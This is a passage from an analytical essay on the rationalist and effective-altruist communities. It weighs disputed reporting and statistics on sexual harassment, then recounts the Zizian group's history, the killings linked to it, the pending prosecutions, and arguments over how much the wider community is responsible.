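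### Old cases and uneven bans

Many rationalists and effective altruists thought Bloomberg's article was misleading. Their main complaint was that Huet gave no dates for most of the incidents, which made them look current even though many were years old. Several commenters also believed they recognised at least one of the unnamed men as someone rationalist groups had already banned, which the article didn't mention. One wrote that the community had discussed these cases at length when they happened, and that the worst time to reopen them was in response to a hostile article.

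Some of this criticism is fair, because a woman deciding whether to attend a meetup in 2023 would want to know whether an accused man was still welcome there. But Huet dated Dill's case to 2018 and reported that CFAR had banned him, so the criticism doesn't apply to the whole article.

Judging the community by the cases its members recognised could also be misleading. A commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, pointed out that a woman is more likely to let a journalist print identifying details if people supported her than if they retaliated against her. The recognisable cases would then be the ones the community had handled best. Another commenter replied that some anonymous women might never have reported anything, so the community had no chance to act. Each explanation may be true of some of the women, but readers could not tell which applied to whom.

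The bans were hard to enforce across a loose network, so attendees could not safely assume that organisers had checked who was banned. One man whom commenters associated with the article was banned from meetups for readers of Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog. In 2020 the organiser of an unofficial online meetup for those readers invited him to speak. The organiser lived in Israel and apparently hadn't heard about the ban, and there was no system for sharing such information. LessWrong carried an announcement of the talk, and nobody objected. A prominent rationalist later apologised for having helped to exclude the same man and said that meetups should admit him, arguing that it is better to give people information than to tell them whom to avoid. Some others doubted the allegations against him.

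Defender (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who works with Dill, defends him in *Brent Dill*, a page of questions and answers. Defender writes that Dill "didn't do anything wrong" and, a line later, that he obviously did something wrong. Defender also says that people close to the matter accept Dill's version of events, but never sets out that version. The page is poor evidence about what happened in 2018, though it shows that some people are still willing to work with Dill and vouch for him.

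### The argument from base rates

The most common statistical defence was that a journalist could compile such a list about any community of several thousand people. Readers can learn little about the rate of abuse from Huet's interviews with eight women if she would have found that many whether abuse was rare or widespread. This argument is correct about rates, but it isn't a response to a complaint about how people treated a woman who came forward. Several commenters also objected that a community devoted to doing better than society shouldn't be content with an average record.

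Residents of the San Francisco house had discussed in a shared document how to live with someone who might have done something terrible. One estimated that between 1 and 10 percent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that the chance of living with such a person was between 27 and 96 percent. Those figures match the chance that at least one of about 31 randomly chosen people has committed an assault (1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.90³¹ ≈ 0.96). But the residents needed to decide about one man whom two women had accused, and the accusations should have counted for far more than the general rate.

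Base rates can also count against the community. A LessWrong commenter asked readers to suppose that 1 percent of men harass women and that 10 percent of a group of 1,000 are women. The group then has 900 men, 9 of whom are harassers, and 100 women. An evenly split group of the same size has 5 harassers and 500 women. If each harasser targets one woman, a woman's risk is 9 percent in the first group and 1 percent in the second. Men in the first group would have to be nine times less likely to harass anyone for the women to be equally safe.

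The ninefold risk in the example depends heavily on its assumptions. TIME cites a 2020 survey in which more than 70 percent of effective altruists were male, and at 70 percent the risk would be about 2.3 times that of an even split. The example also assumes that each harasser targets a fixed number of women. If he instead harasses a fixed share of the women he meets, a woman's risk depends only on how many harassers are around, and the risk in the original example would be 1.8 times that of an even split.

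Alexander had tested a similar prediction in *SSC Survey Results* (2018), using answers from his blog's readers. Before analysing the data, he predicted that women in male-dominated scientific and technical fields would report more harassment at work, because more men would be focused on fewer women. Instead, 12 percent of 212 women in those fields reported it, against 25 percent of 161 women in more balanced fields, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Men in technical fields also admitted to less harassment. He warned that he had long doubted the media's picture of technology as unusually bad for women, and that readers should be sceptical of a survey that confirms its author's opinion. The result still makes it hard to infer a group's harassment rate from its gender ratio alone. It may not carry over to a community where people also live together and date each other,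 because workplace rules don't cover their social lives.

### What the figures measure

Alexander later split the same survey's answers by whether respondents identified with EA. Of the 99 women who did, 18 percent said that someone had harassed them at work, compared with 20 percent of the 270 who did not. Outside work, the figures were 57 and 61 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few women, the true rate at work could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower among those who identified with EA to 7 points higher.

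The questions covered harassment by anyone at any point in a woman's life, so an effective altruist who had been harassed in an earlier banking job would count among the 18 percent. The survey also reached only people who still read the blog in 2018. To approximate the Bay Area, Alexander looked only at women in California, where the effective altruists were consistently more likely to report harassment. They were also younger and more often bisexual or polyamorous. The gap remained when he adjusted for sexuality and polyamory, but he didn't adjust for age, and the sample was very small. He concluded that the results didn't settle the matter, which seems right, though defenders of the community who cite the 18 percent should also mention the California result.

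A later post on the EA Forum compared reports instead of survey answers. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism had handled about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and the post classed three to six of them as clearly involving sexual misconduct. Among an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 effective altruists, that is 0.03 to 0.13 percent a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT received reports of misconduct at a rate of 0.6 to 2 percent a year and opened formal investigations at a rate of 0.09 to 0.17 percent.

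Low figures like these can mean that misconduct is rare or that few people report it. The post gave the example of Durham University in England, which made assault easier to report and then rose to or near the top of the British rankings for reported assaults. A woman who commented on the post said that men had made inappropriate advances to her at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended, and at none of about twenty other professional conferences. She had reported none of it, partly because EA is both a social scene and a profession and she wasn't sure what the rules were. Another woman, who works in Washington, DC, said she had found harassment far more routine there and the response at EA events much better. These are two people's experiences, but the first shows how a count of reports can miss misconduct.

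The comparison also concerns the wrong population. The Centre for Effective Altruism deals with an international movement, and a woman assaulted at a rationalist house in Berkeley may have no reason to contact it. Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at the Centre, told TIME that she received about 20 a year, but that it was hard to compare the movement with wider society without a membership list. The rationalist community has no membership list either.

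Critics added that women who suffer abuse often leave, which lowers the rate found in surveys of those who remain. A defender replied that abuse goes unreported everywhere, so underreporting would distort a comparison between communities only if rationalists reported less of it than others do. A community that values blunt speech might report more, but women who think AI safety is urgent might put up with treatment they would not accept from a hobby club. A survey that included former members could help settle this. In 2023 the Centre's community health team conducted about 40 interviews and analysed survey data on gender and people's experiences in EA, but the university comparison found no published results from this work.

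## The Zizians: the killings, the court cases and the dispute over responsibility

Ziz LaSota, a computer programmer, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. A small group formed around her and her blog, Sinceriously, and outsiders called its members Zizians. Courthouse News reports roughly ten known members. LaSota avoids the name, and her lawyers have told a court that she denies having formed a cult with her friends, according to an Associated Press (AP) report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

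### From the blog to the masked protest

Evan Ratliff described the group's early years in *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (WIRED, February 2025). LaSota had read the Sequences and attended CFAR events. Like many newcomers, she struggled to afford Bay Area rents. In 2017 she and a friend started the Rationalist Fleet, a plan to house rationalists cheaply on boats. They bought an old tugboat, the Caleb, and brought it down the coast from Alaska. Few people wanted to live aboard, and the group eventually abandoned the tug.

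LaSota then broke with MIRI and CFAR. She accused CFAR of discriminating against trans women, and MIRI of using donations to pay off a former employee who was blackmailing it. Her objection to the alleged payment was partly theoretical, because people at MIRI had argued that a rational agent should refuse to pay blackmail.

In November 2019 LaSota, Emma Borhanian, Alexander Leatham and a fourth person drove to a retreat centre in Sonoma County, where CFAR was holding a reunion for workshop alumni. They wore black robes and Guy Fawkes masks, and blocked the way in and out with their vehicles. Someone reported a gun, and a SWAT team came. Officers arrested all four but found no gun. The four later sued, saying officers had mistreated them.

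### Six deaths in three states

By 2022 several members were living in trucks on land in Vallejo, California, that belonged to Curtis Lind, who was about 80. They had stopped paying rent, and Lind went to court to evict them. In August 2022 LaSota apparently drowned in San Francisco Bay. Authorities now allege that she faked her death to escape the charges from the 2019 protest, according to the AP story *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, published by WHYY.

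On November 13, 2022, shortly before the eviction was due, attackers stabbed Lind many times, and he lost an eye. He fired a gun at them, killing Borhanian and wounding Leatham. Prosecutors charged Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, over the attack.

Someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, on New Year's Eve that year, the 30th birthday of their daughter Michelle. Michelle, a member of the group, had fallen out with her parents. Police questioned her in Vermont, where she was living, and briefly detained her at a Pennsylvania hotel in January 2023. Detectives found LaSota hiding in a bathroom there. LaSota wouldn't answer questions, and officers had to carry her out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). She was charged with obstructing the investigation, released on bail, and later disappeared again.

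Lind survived the first attack, but on January 17, 2025, someone stabbed him to death in Vallejo. He had been expected to testify against Leatham and Dao. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a young data scientist, with his murder.

Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont. Prosecutors say the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire on Maland, who died. Another agent wounded Youngblut and killed the passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt, whom the authorities identify as Felix Bauckholt. Youngblut and Snyder had applied for a marriage licence about two months earlier. Michelle Zajko faces a federal charge of lying to a Vermont gun dealer, and VTDigger (2026) reports an allegation that she gave Youngblut one of the guns used in the shooting.

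The commonly cited count of six killings includes two members of the group: Borhanian, whom Lind shot, and Bauckholt, whom a federal agent shot. Prosecutors attribute the other four deaths to people in or near the group. The count excludes the suicides that Jessica Taylor associated with LaSota's circle.

### The prosecutions

Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in western Maryland on February 16, 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. LaSota faces no murder charge in any state.

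| Accused | Case | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | California: murder case over the 2022 attack on Lind | In January 2026, trial moved to August 2026, with Dao's competency unresolved |
| Maximilian Snyder | California: murder of Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Pennsylvania: murder of her parents, conspiracy and burglary | Charges announced in June 2026 |
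| Teresa Youngblut | Vermont, federal: murder of Maland | Not-guilty plea; possible death penalty; hearing set for November 23, 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Vermont, federal: false statements to buy guns | No court appearance by June 2026 |
| Ziz LaSota | Maryland, federal: gun possession as a fugitive | Not-guilty plea; to represent herself, November 2026 |
| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Maryland, state: trespassing, gun and drug charges | Pending in June 2026; Blank on bail since February |

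The California trial date comes from the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026). The court had already postponed the trial several times. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty.

In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the traffic stop, which agents originally described as an immigration check. According to *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026), the defence says officers had watched the pair for several days from January 14, after a hotel worker reported two guests in black tactical clothing. The defence also says a federal agent ordered Maland to make a "pretextual" stop as soon as the car left a Walmart car park. This means using a minor violation as a reason to pull over someone officers want to investigate for something else. American courts often allow such stops, so this alone wouldn't clear Youngblut, but it could damage the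 credibility of the officers who describe what happened next.

Youngblut's lawyers said in July that they had waited 18 months for evidence and received little of it (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). They want full copies of the phones officers used, including personal ones. Prosecutors called the request "impractical, invasive, and unsupported by law" (Keays, *Dispute over evidence preservation heats up in border agent’s killing*, 2026). On September 28, at the first hearing in more than a year, Judge Christina Reiss said she would no longer leave the exchange of evidence unsupervised, and she called the lawyers back for November 23 (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

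The Pennsylvania case is circumstantial. District Attorney Tanner Rouse told reporters "we don't have a smoking gun", though he was certain that Michelle Zajko had been in the house and had arranged the deaths. He doesn't know who else took part. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving at about 11:29 p.m. and, two minutes later, a high-pitched voice shouting what sounded like "Mom". Police also found Zajko's driving licence in the house. The recording matters more than the licence, which she could have left in her parents' home at any time.

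Zajko denies any involvement. In 2025 she released a 20-page letter telling the public it was "being lied to", according to WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*. She has since suggested in court filings that her father was responsible for both deaths. Police found two shell casings in the bedroom but no gun, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

LaSota's federal case in Maryland stalled over whether she was fit to stand trial. Courthouse News reported that in March 2026 her lawyer told the judge she couldn't follow the proceedings, equated being a fugitive with being transgender, and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. The judge ordered an evaluation. LaSota had said she wanted to represent herself, which a defendant must be competent to do. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*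 (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would.

### Animals and divided brains

LaSota holds that killing animals for food is morally comparable to killing people. Many rationalists and effective altruists are vegans, and some think animal suffering is among the world's worst problems. LaSota judged the people around her more harshly. In her view, a researcher who ate meat was taking part in mass murder while claiming to save the world. An AI that served the values of people who ate meat might also allow the slaughter to continue.

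The Banner, citing the AP, reports that she also believes the two hemispheres of the brain can hold different beliefs and have different genders. On her blog, she described the hemispheres as something like two people in one body, each good or not good. She thought very few people had even one good hemisphere. Members tried to separate the hemispheres by keeping one awake while the other slept.

The theory resembles some findings in neuroscience. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, and in experiments the two halves of such a patient's brain can respond to different information. But most people's hemispheres remain connected, and those experiments give no reason to think that each half has its own moral character. The practice may also have made the theory seem more plausible, because people who lose enough sleep can feel detached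 from themselves or hallucinate. Someone who expected to find a second person in their head could have taken those symptoms as evidence of one.

### The rule about threats

Under Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", an agent should take into account that others may predict its choices. For example, a blackmailer who can foresee whether a victim will pay has no reason to threaten one who never does. Refusing looks harmful once a threat has arrived, but the habit of refusing may prevent most threats.

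The Zizians, in Brennan's account, took this to mean that they should always escalate when someone threatened them. Let *g* be what an opponent gains if the target gives in, *c* what the opponent loses in a fight, and *p* the opponent's estimate of the chance that the target will give in. A threat is worth making only if

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

If the opponent gains 10 when the target gives in and loses 90 in a fight, the opponent should threaten only targets who seem more than 90 percent likely to give in. Threatening someone who is certain to fight always loses the opponent 90. If everyone knows the target will fight, nobody makes the threat and the target never has to fight.

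But the rule works only if the opponent knows about it. A landlord who files for eviction estimates *p* from his experience of other tenants, nearly all of whom leave or negotiate. He has no reason to expect an attack, so the rule can't deter him, and the tenants then have to choose between abandoning the rule and using violence over unpaid rent.

Some opponents won't give in even when they understand the rule. Police forces, for example, also want a reputation for never backing down, and they can send more officers each time. When two sides with this policy meet, each waits for the other to yield, and the fight escalates until the weaker side loses.

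A mistake also leads to large losses. If a tenant loses 10 by giving in and 1,000 by fighting, the rule helps only if it prevents more than 99 percent of the threats the tenant would otherwise face, which a reputation known to a few dozen blog readers can't do.

Yudkowsky's theory recommends refusing to give in when an opponent's decision depends on predicting that refusal. It doesn't require an agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer to attack him as well. The Zizians refused even when their opponents' decisions didn't depend on such a prediction. Still, they were working with a rationalist idea, and Taylor told the AP in 2025 that they had taken such ideas so far that they thought it reasonable to withhold rent and resist eviction.

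### Who is responsible

That borrowing is central to the case against the wider community. Max Read, who called rationalism a breeding ground for such groups, saw the Zizians as continuous with it. Like Brennan, he blames a habit of distrusting ordinary intuitions and the belief that the future of the world is at stake.

The group also found members among people the rationalist community attracts. LaSota had attended the community's workshops, and Snyder had won money in an AI safety research contest. After his arrest, Snyder wrote an open letter urging Yudkowsky to become a vegan, so he evidently still cared what Yudkowsky thought. Michelle Zajko, a former NASA intern with two degrees, came to the group less directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025) attributes her involvement to online chatrooms.

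Rationalists reply that the group was their enemy, and that a community of thousands can hardly have endorsed ten people it banned. The group picketed CFAR, and LaSota's blog portrayed the community's leaders as corrupt. Organisers excluded its members from events, and an anonymous rationalist set up a website warning people about the group well before the killings of 2025.

This is a good answer to the claim that rationalists approved of the violence, but Read's argument is about the group's origins. Exclusion protected other rationalists, but it left the members with fewer friends who could argue with them, which may have made the group more dangerous. It is hard to see what else organisers should have done after the protest, and readmitting the protesters would have put other people at risk. Anna Salamon of CFAR accepted some responsibility for the earlier period, telling NBC News in 2025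 that in hindsight the organisation had been creating the conditions for a cult.

Brennan thinks the Zizians' beliefs drove the violence, but calls this account speculative. Others have offered political explanations. The Washington Examiner described the group as a "transgender death-obsessed cult", and Zajko has presented the Vermont case as an example of government tyranny. But political campaigns usually choose targets for what they represent, whereas Lind was a landlord in a dispute with his tenants, and the Zajkos were a member's parents. Maland did represent the state, but he was the one who stopped the car. Millions of people share the group's views on gender or animals without harming anyone.

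Mental illness may have contributed. Courts have questioned whether LaSota and Dao were competent to stand trial, but competency depends on whether a defendant can follow the proceedings now, often after a long time in jail, so it is weak evidence of anyone's state of mind in 2022. The evidence that isolation contributed is stronger, because the members lived on boats and in trucks, and some had lost touch with their families. But isolation alone doesn't explain why their ideas led to violence, and it probably combined with belief, as in Brennan's general account.

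If the accusations are true, Brennan's explanation fits the first attack on Lind well, since the attackers responded to an eviction with extreme force. Lind's killing in 2025 also fits, though silencing a witness is an obvious motive that doesn't depend on decision theory. The Vermont shooting fits if Youngblut fired first, as prosecutors say. The Pennsylvania killings are harder to explain, because the only recent contact prosecutors have described was a text message Rita Zajko sent hours before she died, apologising for the rift with her daughter. Rouse said it was difficult to identify a motive.

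The members also didn't always escalate. LaSota resisted passively at the Pennsylvania hotel. In Maryland, the three had guns and wore ammunition on their belts when police confronted them, and Zajko faces a charge of resisting arrest. But a state trooper testified that LaSota told him they were willing to leave, and the arrests ended without a shootout.
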